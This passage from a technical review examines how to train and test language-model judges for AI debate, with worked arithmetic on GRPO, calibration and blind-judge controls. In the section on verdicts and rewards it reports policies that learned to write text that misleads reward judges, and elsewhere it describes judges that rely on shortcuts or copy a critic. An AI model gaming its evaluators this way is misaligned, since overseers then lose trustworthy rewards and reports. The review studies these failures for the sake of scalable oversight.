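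Most of that gain appears only with the ensemble. A single judge trained on debates improved the student by 0.2 points on three datasets, which could easily be noise, and not at all on the fourth. Four judges trained on the same debates with different random seeds did little better, while four trained on separate debates produced the larger improvement.

Averaging should have this effect. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Judges that read the same debate see the same misleading arguments, so ρ is high and averaging helps less. Giving each judge a separate debate lowers ρ. The formula also predicts diminishing returns from adding judges, and Lang and colleagues found that five or six judges did about as well as four.

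They did not report results for an ensemble of weak models without debates, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from averaging four models. They also reported the accuracy of the students but not of the debate-trained judges. Students trained on labels from consultancy scored 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than those trained on labels from a single debate judge. This slightly favours debate, but the consultant had one turn while the debaters had three.

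Debate had little room to improve accuracy in this setting because the weak model already scored 86–90% alone on the three informative datasets and the debaters were only twice its size. Adding transcripts did no visible harm, which is encouraging because a 7B model could have struggled with the extra text. But the results are weak evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model to judge arguments.

### Practical choices

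George and colleagues trained judges on 500 transcripts, Arnesen and colleagues on about 1,600, and Lang and colleagues on up to 10,000 per dataset. None of them trained the same judge on different amounts of data and compared the results, which would be inexpensive and more informative than comparing these studies. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) guesses that debate will need as much human feedback, for debaters and judges together, as companies already collect for training chatbots.

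The choice of debates to add to the training data may matter as much as the number. George and colleagues got a negative result when they trained judges on debates between models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They think the judge learned to ignore the debates, which would make sense if many of the speeches carried little information.

**Base model.** George and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on the same 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, about exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3.5 reached 73% accuracy and GPT-4o mini reached 79%. When trained on the questions without debates, they scored 69% and 73%, so about four of the six points between the judges came from what the models could do without any debate. A better base model makes a more accurate judge, but this is weak evidence about whether it is better at judging. The two models also differ in more than size, and no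 debate study has trained judges of several sizes from one model family.

It may be wise to choose a judge from a different model family than the debaters. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* describes leaving each judge's own answers out of its training data, because models have trouble evaluating their own output. No one has tested whether a judge has the same problem with speeches by copies of itself.

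**Full or low-rank updates.** Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while a rank-128 update has about 1 million. Arnesen and colleagues used rank 128 for their debaters to save memory, but trained the judge through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nobody has compared the two methods on a debate judge. With a few hundred transcripts, low-rank updates seem the natural place to start because they need less memory. But a million numbers are enough to memorise a small dataset, so validation data is still necessary.

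**When to stop.** Lang and colleagues made two passes through the data, the default in the code they built on. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, which trained the judge alongside the debaters, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. Accuracy was still rising at the last step reported, so the best stopping point can't be determined from these figures.

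Training usually stops when performance on held-out questions stops improving, but accuracy and loss can reach that point at different times. If a judge's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 60% to 99%, its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on that debate rises from 0.9 to 4.6. Held-out loss is therefore the better guide if the judge's confidence will serve as a reward, because accuracy can keep improving while the judge's probabilities become too extreme to train a debater on.

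## Training a judge by reinforcement learning

The judges described so far name a winner straight after reading the debate, with no chance to check a quotation or work through an argument first. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a judge to reason before its verdict, but it needs examples of reasoning to imitate, and most collections of human verdicts contain only an answer and a confidence. Reinforcement learning needs only the answer, because the judge writes its own reasoning and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct verdict.

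Nearly all the evidence on this method comes from judges that read plain answers to a question, with nobody arguing for or against them.

### One update

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each transcript, the judge writes several independent pieces of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. A verdict that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and any other verdict gets 0. Each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

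Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R).

Suppose debater B is right in the debate about the travelling family, and the judge samples eight verdicts, five of which choose B. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets −0.625/0.484 = −1.29.

Training then raises the probability of every token in the five correct samples and lowers the probability of every token in the three wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. With the common limit of 20%, if a token had a probability of 0.50 when the judge wrote it, that sample stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.60, or stops lowering it once it reaches 0.40.

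If all eight verdicts on a transcript agree, every reward equals the average and the transcript doesn't change the judge. (*JudgeLRM* (2025), an early use of GRPO for judging pairs of plain answers, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, confident mistakes change the judge most. A judge that gives the right side a 2% chance will produce at least one correct verdict in eight only 15% of the time, so reinforcement learning corrects such mistakes slowly. It also gives some protection against wrong labels, since a mislabelled transcript has no effect when the verdicts are unanimous.

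### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Every token in a sample gets the same advantage, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. One of the five correct samples might choose B because A's quotation is about having children and has nothing to do with missions, and another because a hundred million dollars sounds like a good reason to travel. Both samples get an advantage of +0.77. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which covers models that check images, warns that a verdict-only reward is easy to exploit by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

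A simple model shows when training reinforces a bad habit. Suppose that on every transcript a fraction p of the judge's samples are correct, and that some shortcut, such as favouring the longer speech, gives the right answer on a fraction a of transcripts. The average advantage of a sample that uses the shortcut is

(a − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose a shortcut gives the right verdict 60% of the time and the judge is right 55% of the time. The shortcut's average advantage, normalized by the standard deviation of the rewards, is then +0.10, so training encourages it. Once the judge's accuracy reaches 75%, the advantage is −0.35, and training discourages the shortcut. A mediocre shortcut can therefore spread early and disappear later if the judge learns a better method, but one that works on nearly all the training transcripts will stay.

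Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict might help. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B judge of plain answers to write out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before its verdict. The reward depended partly on where an error arose (the first assessments, the discussion or the final judgment) and partly on whether evaluators changed their positions for the better. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the judge chose correctly in both answer orders for 68% of pairs, compared with 55% for a specialised 70B judge. The two judges differ in base model and training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of these rewards. Rewarding changes of position could also reinforce poor arguments, because an evaluator can move to the right answer after hearing one.

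### The same verdict in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges with 8B and 70B parameters to compare two plain answers. They built 22,000 training pairs in which they knew the better answer. The worse answer reached a wrong result in the mathematics pairs, and in the chat pairs a model had written it in response to a distorted version of the user's request. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 59.2% for the 8B judge and from 65.7% to 72.9% for the 70B judge.

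The small judge still changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tried a stricter reward, which was 1 only if the judge was correct in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets half the available reward under the ordinary rule but none under the stricter one.

With the stricter reward, the judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 29% of pairs, down about eight percentage points. The share it got right in both orders rose by about five points, from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share it got wrong in both rose by about three. The judge became more consistent, but its accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%.

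On JudgeBench, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, but this could easily be chance. In another experiment, wrong verdicts earned −1 instead of 0. That change should have no effect, because subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages. Yet that judge scored 44.9%, 2.9 points above the original. Unless the two runs treated malformed outputs differently, randomness in training can produce a gap of that size.

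*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares verdicts across the two answer orders within the training algorithm, again for pairs of plain answers. The judge writes 32 verdicts on each pair, 16 in each order. Each verdict gets the sum of two advantages, one relative to all 32 verdicts and one relative to the 16 in the same order.

Grouping the verdicts from both answer orders together has the clearest benefit for a judge that always picks the first answer. All 16 of its verdicts are right when the better answer comes first, and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. If GRPO treats the orders as separate groups, every advantage is zero and training doesn't correct the habit. If it groups all 32 verdicts together, the average reward is 0.5, so the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then pushes the judge towards the better answer in both orders.

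Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge model, and trained it in several ways on about 10,000 pairs. The table gives results in per cent on 350 JudgeBench pairs.

| Training method | Right in both orders | Same answer chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 73.4 |
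| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 |
| GRPO, advantage relative to all 32 verdicts only | 49.1 | 69.4 |
| GRPO, both advantages | 56.9 | 81.1 |

With 350 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The full method also did best on a second benchmark of 1,483 pairs, scoring 45.0% against 42.0% for the runner-up, which makes its lead more credible.

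Their main result is that the 7B judge outperforms GPT-4o by 6.7%, a relative margin based on average scores of 50.35 and 47.18 across three benchmarks. But the three scores they list for GPT-4o average 48.8, which would make the lead about 3%, or 1.6 points. Their judge is well ahead on JudgeBench (56.9% against 50.3%) and slightly behind on the other two. That is still a good result for a small model, although OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model, scored 83.7% on JudgeBench without any training as a judge.

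The training also had a cost. On a test of judging helpful and harmless chat answers, the same judge fell from 83% to 78%.

A consistency reward can carry over to debates with simultaneous speeches, but not to the format where a critic replies to a proposed solution.

### A critic trained as a judge

In their 2026 experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues kept the judge frozen, but in a side experiment they trained the critic model to do a judge's job. The critic read a single solution to a mathematics problem, written by a frozen model, and assessed whether it was correct without reading a debate. Its reward depended on whether its assessment matched the answer key, and it learned to classify solutions with what the researchers call "reasonable validation performance".

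Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to keep its first assessment.

The critic model could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions, but getting the judge to accept them was harder, which is a reason to consider training the judge itself. However, the critic had been chosen as the stronger of the two models. The weaker judge was not trained on the same labels, and it might not have learned as much if it had been.

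### From verdicts to rewards

A reward of 1 or 0 teaches the judge to always choose the side that is more likely to be right, which is a disadvantage if the judge will later train debaters. Suppose debater A is right in 60% of the transcripts that look alike to the judge. A judge that chooses A 60% of the time is correct in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while one that always chooses A is correct in 60%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the judge's probability of choosing A towards 100%, whereas the supervised loss would have left it at 60%. The share of sampled verdicts that favour A then no longer shows how strong A's case is.

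One remedy is to have the judge write a probability c that A is right and to set the reward at 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if A is right and 0 otherwise. If A is right 60% of the time, the average reward is highest at c = 0.6. Near that value, a small increase in c raises the reward by 0.8 per unit of c when A is right and lowers it by 1.2 per unit when B is right. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the gain and the loss are both 0.48, so they cancel.

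GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this. It rescales the gain and the loss to the same size, so all that matters is which side is right more often, and training pushes c towards 1. A team that wants calibrated probabilities should therefore leave out the division, as some variants of GRPO do.

Calibration also doesn't protect against a model that learns to exploit the judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using judges that score single plain answers. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, whose scores from 0 to 9 they treated as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 examples.

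Supervised fine-tuning taught the non-reasoning judges to write a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the judge's score. An error of two points gives a reward of 0.95, and an error of nine points gives 0. Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO stage mainly fixed formatting, with malformed outputs falling from 5–10% to under 1%.

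On held-out answers, both kinds of judge agreed closely with the gold standard. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3 and the 14B non-reasoning judge 87.8.

Liu and colleagues next used the trained judges to supply rewards for three small language models, which they call policies, over as many as 1,200 training steps. Nearly all the policies ended up with almost the highest possible score from the judge that trained them. The gold-standard judge's scores differed much more:

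- With non-reasoning judges, the policies' gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.
- With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold-standard scores kept rising. A 1.7B reasoning judge made the exploitation less severe, but scores still fell eventually.

Agreement on held-out answers did not predict whether the policies would exploit a judge. When the 14B non-reasoning judge also received scoring criteria written by the gold-standard judge, its agreement rose to 89.7, slightly above that of the 8B reasoning judge, but the policies still exploited it.

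The reasoning judges were also less successful than they seemed. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy with very high scores and found that it had learned to write text that misleads judges. The text misled both the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The rising gold-standard scores therefore partly measured how well the policy misled judges.

One likely reason is that the reasoning judges had imitated the gold-standard judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to mislead one also misled the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 made similar mistakes.

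The reasoning judges also depended on that imitation. Liu and colleagues trained two by reinforcement learning alone, the procedure described at the start of this section. The 8B judge reached an agreement of 86.0, and policies exploited both judges about as badly as they had exploited the non-reasoning ones. Longer reasoning helped. A judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens was easier to exploit than one that used 200, and a judge that used nearly 1,000 produced policies that scored higher with the gold standard than those from either of the other two.

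They repeated the main comparison with judges that choose between two plain answers, which is closer to a debate judge's task. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. Again, the policy trained on the non-reasoning judge exploited it, while the policy trained on the reasoning judge scored well by writing misleading outputs.

Imitating explanations helped here and hurt in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but the two studies used different teachers. Xu and colleagues used explanations from Llama-3.1-70B and suspect that its ability limited what the judge could learn. Where imitation helped, the teacher was also the standard of correctness, so its explanations always led to the "right" score. A team training a debate judge has no such teacher, but it could ask a strong model to explain its verdicts and keep only the explanations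 that end in the correct answer. Qian and colleagues did this for plain answers, keeping about 8,500 of 20,000 examples before starting reinforcement learning.

### Judges that read debates

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a reasoning judge by reinforcement learning on debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its debates are cooperative. Two copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. Neither copy has to defend a side, so they can agree.

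A third model, the moderator, reads the latest round and either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. Hu and colleagues trained it by GRPO with groups of eight, using debates on 1,000 questions. The reward had three parts: one for the correct format, one for stopping only when a debater had already proposed the right answer, and one for a correct final answer.

With Llama-3.1-8B in all three roles, accuracy on 500 multiple-choice exam questions rose from 61.6% to 67.2% after training. The number of questions on which a debater proposed the right answer but the moderator gave a wrong final answer fell from 77 to 15. Debaters also proposed the right answer on fewer questions (351 instead of 385), perhaps because the trained moderator ended the debate sooner.

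A smaller 3B model moderating the 8B debaters also improved, from 61.4% to 65.6% on the same exam questions and from 60.6% to 71.2% on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. It got worse on a small set of competition mathematics problems.

These gains came from the whole system, including the decision about when to stop the debate. When Hu and colleagues fixed the debate at three rounds and let the trained 8B moderator choose only the final answer, it beat the untrained moderator on three benchmarks and lost on two. On the yes/no questions, it scored 62.0%, compared with 68.8% for the untrained moderator. This setting is closest to what a debate judge does, so the study gives only weak support for the claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model to weigh arguments. The test may be a little unfair to the trained moderator, though, because it had to answer when it might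 have asked for another round.

The training procedure needs no changes for debate, because a verdict has two possible values and a label to check it against, just like a choice between two plain answers. But the skills a judge learns from plain answers may be less useful for judging debates. The judges in *J1* learned to write their own reference answer and compare both candidates with it. That works for a mathematics problem the judge can solve, but not for a question that is too hard for it or about a story it can't see.

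The wrong answers in *J1* also differ from those in a debate. They came from failed attempts at a problem or from responses to a distorted request, and nobody had written them to withstand scrutiny. A debater assigned the wrong side tries to hide its weakest point and also attacks the correct answer. A judge trained only on plain answers would have had no practice with either tactic.

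## Checking that the judge uses the debate

Fine-tuning can make a judge more accurate without teaching it to use the debate. The judge may learn about the subject from the training questions, or just learn to give its verdict in the right format. It may also learn to recognise the quirks of wrong answers.

Those quirks can help a model pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 23% for the same model before fine-tuning. On a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark with two options per question, it was right 83% of the time.

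*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question whose options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that can't see the question might pick the soda because it is the only drink, or it might use some knowledge to infer that the question is probably about recycling. A debate judge could use either method to choose an answer without reading the speeches.

A blind judge, trained on the same questions, answers and labels but without the speeches, is the control for whether the ordinary judge uses the debate. The blind judge can learn any pattern in that shared data, so any extra accuracy in the ordinary judge should come from the debates. An untrained judge is a poor control because the accuracy gap would also include gains from training that don't depend on the debates.

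### GPT-4o debates and a blind judge

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George et al., 2024) used this control, following Anthropic's 2023 experiments. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the most plausible of the nine wrong options so that each debater had one answer to defend. Choosing a plausible option probably removed the easiest clues to the wrong answer. But GPT-4-Turbo had written many of MMLU-Pro's wrong options, so a judge could still have learned to recognise them by their wording.

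Two copies of GPT-4o debated each question over three turns. They wrote their opening statements independently, then replied to each other after reasoning on a private scratchpad. George and colleagues fine-tuned the judges on 500 transcripts with the correct answers as labels and tested them on 1,000 questions. They also tested best-of-4 debaters, with another GPT-4o as the scoring model. In another test, the debaters were copies of the judge's base model, so neither side was more capable than the judge.

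| Judge | Debaters | Blind judge (%) | With debate (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 69.2 | 73.15 | 3.95 | 1.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o, best of 4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.2 | 69.75 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 73.0 | 79.25 | 6.25 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, best of 4 | 73.0 | 79.75 | 6.75 | 3.6 |
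| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 73.0 | 77.65 | 4.65 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.8 | 82.85 | 3.05 | 1.75 |

The last column is an approximate significance test. An accuracy of p measured on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two independent accuracies add. For GPT-4o mini judging GPT-4o, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.73 × 0.27/1000 + 0.7925 × 0.2075/1000) = 0.019,

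or 1.9 points, so a gain of 6.25 points is 3.3 standard errors. Anything above about two is significant at the usual threshold. The gains of around six points are therefore hard to put down to chance, while GPT-4o's three points could easily be noise. GPT-3.5 gained six points only against best-of-4 debaters, and its gain from ordinary GPT-4o debates falls right at the threshold.

This test is somewhat crude, because both judges answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. A better test uses only the questions on which they disagree. With debate, the GPT-4o judge got about 30 more questions right than the blind judge. If the two disagreed on 300 questions, the standard error is √300, or about 17 questions, and the gain is 1.8 standard errors. If they disagreed on 200, the gain is 2.2 standard errors, which would count as significant. The published accuracies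 don't show how often the judges disagreed.

Both calculations also leave out the randomness of fine-tuning, which may have caused the 2.9-point gap between two nearly equivalent *J1* training runs. Repeating each fine-tuning run a few times would show how much of a three-point gain could be due to this randomness.

One commenter concluded that judges learn to rely on the debate when the debaters are more capable than they are, but not when the debaters are their equals. The results only weakly support this. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debates between copies of itself, and using GPT-4o debaters added another 1.6 points, which is less than one standard error. The GPT-3.5 results fit the claim better, since it gained almost nothing from debates between its own copies, but that may be because GPT-3.5 is a poor debater.

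With GPT-4o debating, GPT-4o mini reached 79.25%, almost the same as the 79.8% that a blind GPT-4o judge scored. The debates seem to have conveyed most of GPT-4o's knowledge, as intended. But the judge could also have reached that score by detecting which copy of GPT-4o was arguing against its own belief. George and colleagues note that models trained to be helpful and harmless may argue less well against their own knowledge. Comparison with a blind judge can't rule this out, because the clue would be in the speeches, which a blind judge doesn't see.

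### Separating training from debate

George and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as a judge without fine-tuning. This judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model debated, and they present this as evidence that fine-tuning is necessary. However, the blind judge had been fine-tuned on 500 similar questions, so the untrained judge may have used the debates reasonably well and still lost. To check this, we would need the accuracy of an untrained judge with no debate, which is missing.

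A more recent experiment tests all four combinations of training and debate. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to decide whether YouTube videos were scams. A prosecutor argues that the video is a scam, a defender argues that it isn't, and the judge sees the transcript along with frames and text from the video. In their main setup, both debaters and the judge are fine-tuned versions of the same 8B model. The table gives results on 1,324 test videos, and the last column covers 543 innocent videos that contain something suspicious.

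| Judge | Accuracy (%) | False alarms on suspicious-looking innocent videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no debate | 82.3 | 34.8 |
| Untrained, with debate | 80.9 | 39.6 |
| Trained without debates | 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Trained with debates, none at test | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Trained with debates, debate at test | 93.4 | 4.4 |

The full system scores 11.1 points higher than the untrained model, but training without debates accounts for 10.4 of those points. The remaining 0.7 is less than one standard error. Showing the trained judge a debate at test time adds 0.1 points, or about one video. With a second base model, the full system beat the judge trained without debates by 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

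At test time, the debate cut false alarms on the suspicious-looking videos from about 33 to 24. Wang and colleagues emphasise this fall and take it as a sign that debate helps the judge interpret context. But total accuracy hardly changed, so the judge must have made nearly as many new mistakes elsewhere. It may just have become more reluctant to call anything a scam.

Debate could add little here because the judge could see the video and the debaters were no more capable than the judge. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains with GPT-4o debaters, but it shows that a comparison with an untrained judge can be very misleading.

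### Debaters of mixed skill

George and colleagues give no figures for their negative result with debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They guess that the judge eventually learned to ignore the debates. This is plausible, because the GPT-3.5 judge gained only half a point even when it trained on GPT-3.5 debates alone.

But a judge that considers the debate can still have the same accuracy as a blind one. Suppose its own opinion is right 70% of the time, and the more convincing side is right 80% of the time in strong debates and 50% in weak ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, the more convincing side is right 65% of the time overall. A judge that can't tell strong debates from weak ones should therefore keep its own opinion whenever the debate contradicts it, and it will give the same verdict as the blind judge on every question.

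Its confidence will still differ from the blind judge's, which is always 70%. If the judge's opinion and the debate err independently, their log-odds add. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the opinion and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for the debate, so the judge should be 81% confident when the two agree and 56% confident when they conflict. Using the debate lowers the average cross-entropy loss from 0.61 to 0.57 but leaves accuracy at 70%. If the same judge had trained only on strong debates, it would have followed the debate in every conflict and been right 80% of the time.

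The first check is whether the mixed-skill judge's probabilities change when the speeches do. If the judge has learned to ignore debates, its probabilities shouldn't change, and its loss on held-out questions should match the blind judge's. The word "eventually" also implies that the judge relies on the speeches early in training and later stops. Copies of the model saved at different points in training would show whether this happened.

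One could also test the judge on GPT-4o debates and GPT-3.5 debates separately. If only the GPT-4o debates help, the judge has learned to tell good debates from bad, and the negative result came from averaging the two sets. If neither set helps, one could retrain the judge with the debaters' names in the transcript. If the debates then help, they contained useful information, but the judge couldn't tell which ones were reliable without the names.

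Another possible explanation is that the judge had too few good examples to learn from. If the training set stayed at 500 transcripts, a mixture would have contained far fewer GPT-4o debates. Training a judge on that smaller number of GPT-4o debates, without the other debates, would test this.

### Checking claims or copying the critic

If a judge that reads the debate beats a blind judge, the speeches helped, but the comparison doesn't show how. Elasky and colleagues' results with untrained judges suggest what training would have to teach. Debate helped in three of the five pairings they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking its word for them.

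In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected inputs where s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and a trivial case and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

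In one unsuccessful case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input, though it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table that the program had a special case for zero and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence. Tracing the code on that input would have shown that the critic was right to object.

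It is less clear from the overall results whether the judge is checking the critic or copying it. In the successful Qwen pairing, the critic's decision to agree or disagree was right on 89.4% of the programming problems, while the judge was right on 87.9% after reading the full debate, so copying the critic would have worked slightly better. The rates of checking come from Claude Opus, which reviewed a sample of the transcripts, and no person verified its labels.

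In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that in the same Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably just accepting the critic's verdict. That seems too strong, since a judge that always did so would have recalls of 1 and 0. The problems that fool the critic are probably also harder, which would lower the judge's recall even if it checked everything.

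A judge can learn during training to copy the critic's verdict. If the critic is right 89% of the time and the judge is less accurate alone, the labels reward trusting the critic. The trained judge would then comfortably outperform a blind judge without examining any arguments, but it would be easy to exploit once the critic has an incentive to mislead it.

One could catch this with a second control, another judge trained on the solution and the critic's decision but not the critic's reasons. If it does as well as the judge that reads the full debate, the arguments add nothing. One should also report test accuracy separately for debates in which the critic is wrong, because copying the critic's decision always fails there.

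These experiments also show how much debate's benefit depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. When they replaced the Qwen judge with a larger model, the score with consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score with debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge needed less help. A simpler prompt for the original judge cut the advantage to 7 points. Fine-tuning could easily shrink the advantage too, so a blind judge needs as much training and as good a prompt as the judge it is compared with.

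Consultancy can be too easy a baseline. After adding mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But when gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics, it scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it read only the proposed solution. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's extra speeches led the judge to accept wrong solutions. Debate had a clear advantage over reading only the solution in four of the eight combinations.

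A commenter pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges that divide their verdicts evenly, which a judge in consultancy tends not to do. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses "correct" at random half the time scores 0.50, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.40. Elasky and colleagues therefore recalculated their results with Youden's J, which adds the judge's recall on correct solutions to its recall on incorrect ones and subtracts 1. A judge that guesses at random scores 0 however it divides its verdicts. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five combinations.

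### Changing the speeches

One can also test a trained judge by changing its input, which requires no new training. The table gives the expected results for three kinds of judge.

| Change to the transcript | Judge that ignores the speeches | Judge that goes by how debaters sound | Judge that weighs the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches come from another question | Same verdict | Favours the speaker who was honest in the other debate | Falls back on its own knowledge |
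| Each debater's speeches are attached to the other answer | Same verdict | Follows the speaker to the other answer | Keeps the answer that the better speeches support, or becomes less confident |
| One side's speeches are missing | Same verdict | Believes the remaining speaker if it sounds honest | Moves towards the remaining side if its argument is good |

Speeches from another question are the most informative of these. Half of the tests should pair the originally honest speaker with the right answer, and the other half with the wrong one. Neither speaker then says anything relevant, so a judge that weighs arguments should do about as well as a blind judge. If it still does as well as it did with real debates, its earlier gain didn't come from what the debaters said. If it picks the originally honest speaker much more than half the time, it has learned what honest debaters sound like.

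The other question should be on an unrelated subject, because a debate on a related question could well contain something useful. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. These people's accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, though the difference wasn't significant.

The results of attaching each speech to the opposite answer are harder to interpret, because a judge may keep its verdict whether it ignores the speeches or reads them carefully. Swapping the order of the debaters is a different test, which leaves each speech with its own answer and only checks for position bias.

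Replacing speeches with irrelevant ones is also a better test than deleting them. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the problem changed the scores very little. Pairing the solution with a different problem changed them more, and altering the numbers in the problem generally changed them most. In one test, using a scoring model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%, and to 66.1% when the model was not shown the problems. A solution usually reveals much of the problem it answers, so the model could still score solutions without seeing the problems. Similarly, a debater's reply often repeats enough of the opponent's case that deleting the opponent's speeches removes less information than it seems to.

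A judge that has only been given two-sided debates may also do badly when one side is removed, because the input is unfamiliar. In *MADRAG*, an essay-scoring system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue before an untrained judge, the judge's scores barely agreed with the reference scores when it read only the sceptic's arguments. *MADRAG* (2026) suggests that purely negative arguments push the judge to mark too low. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the judge had been weighing both sides properly. Including some incomplete transcripts in training helps. Wang and colleagues gave their judge examples without a transcript for a quarter of the training videos, so it was also trained to work without one.

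One-sided transcripts show which way a judge can be pushed. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-235B as an untrained judge that could see the videos. It wrongly called 8.1% of innocent videos scams when it read no arguments, 10.1% when it read only a prosecutor's, and 4.6% when it read only a defender's. Its overall accuracy fell with either side's arguments alone, so the speeches influenced its verdicts without making them more accurate.

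Resistance to bad arguments can be just as misleading, because a judge that ignored every speech would never be swayed by one. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a misleading argument made a judge abandon a correct verdict. This happened to 12.9% of correct verdicts from the judge trained without debates and 2.2% from the one trained with them. That is a large improvement, but to tell whether the judge uses the debate, one also needs to know how often a good argument corrects a wrong verdict.

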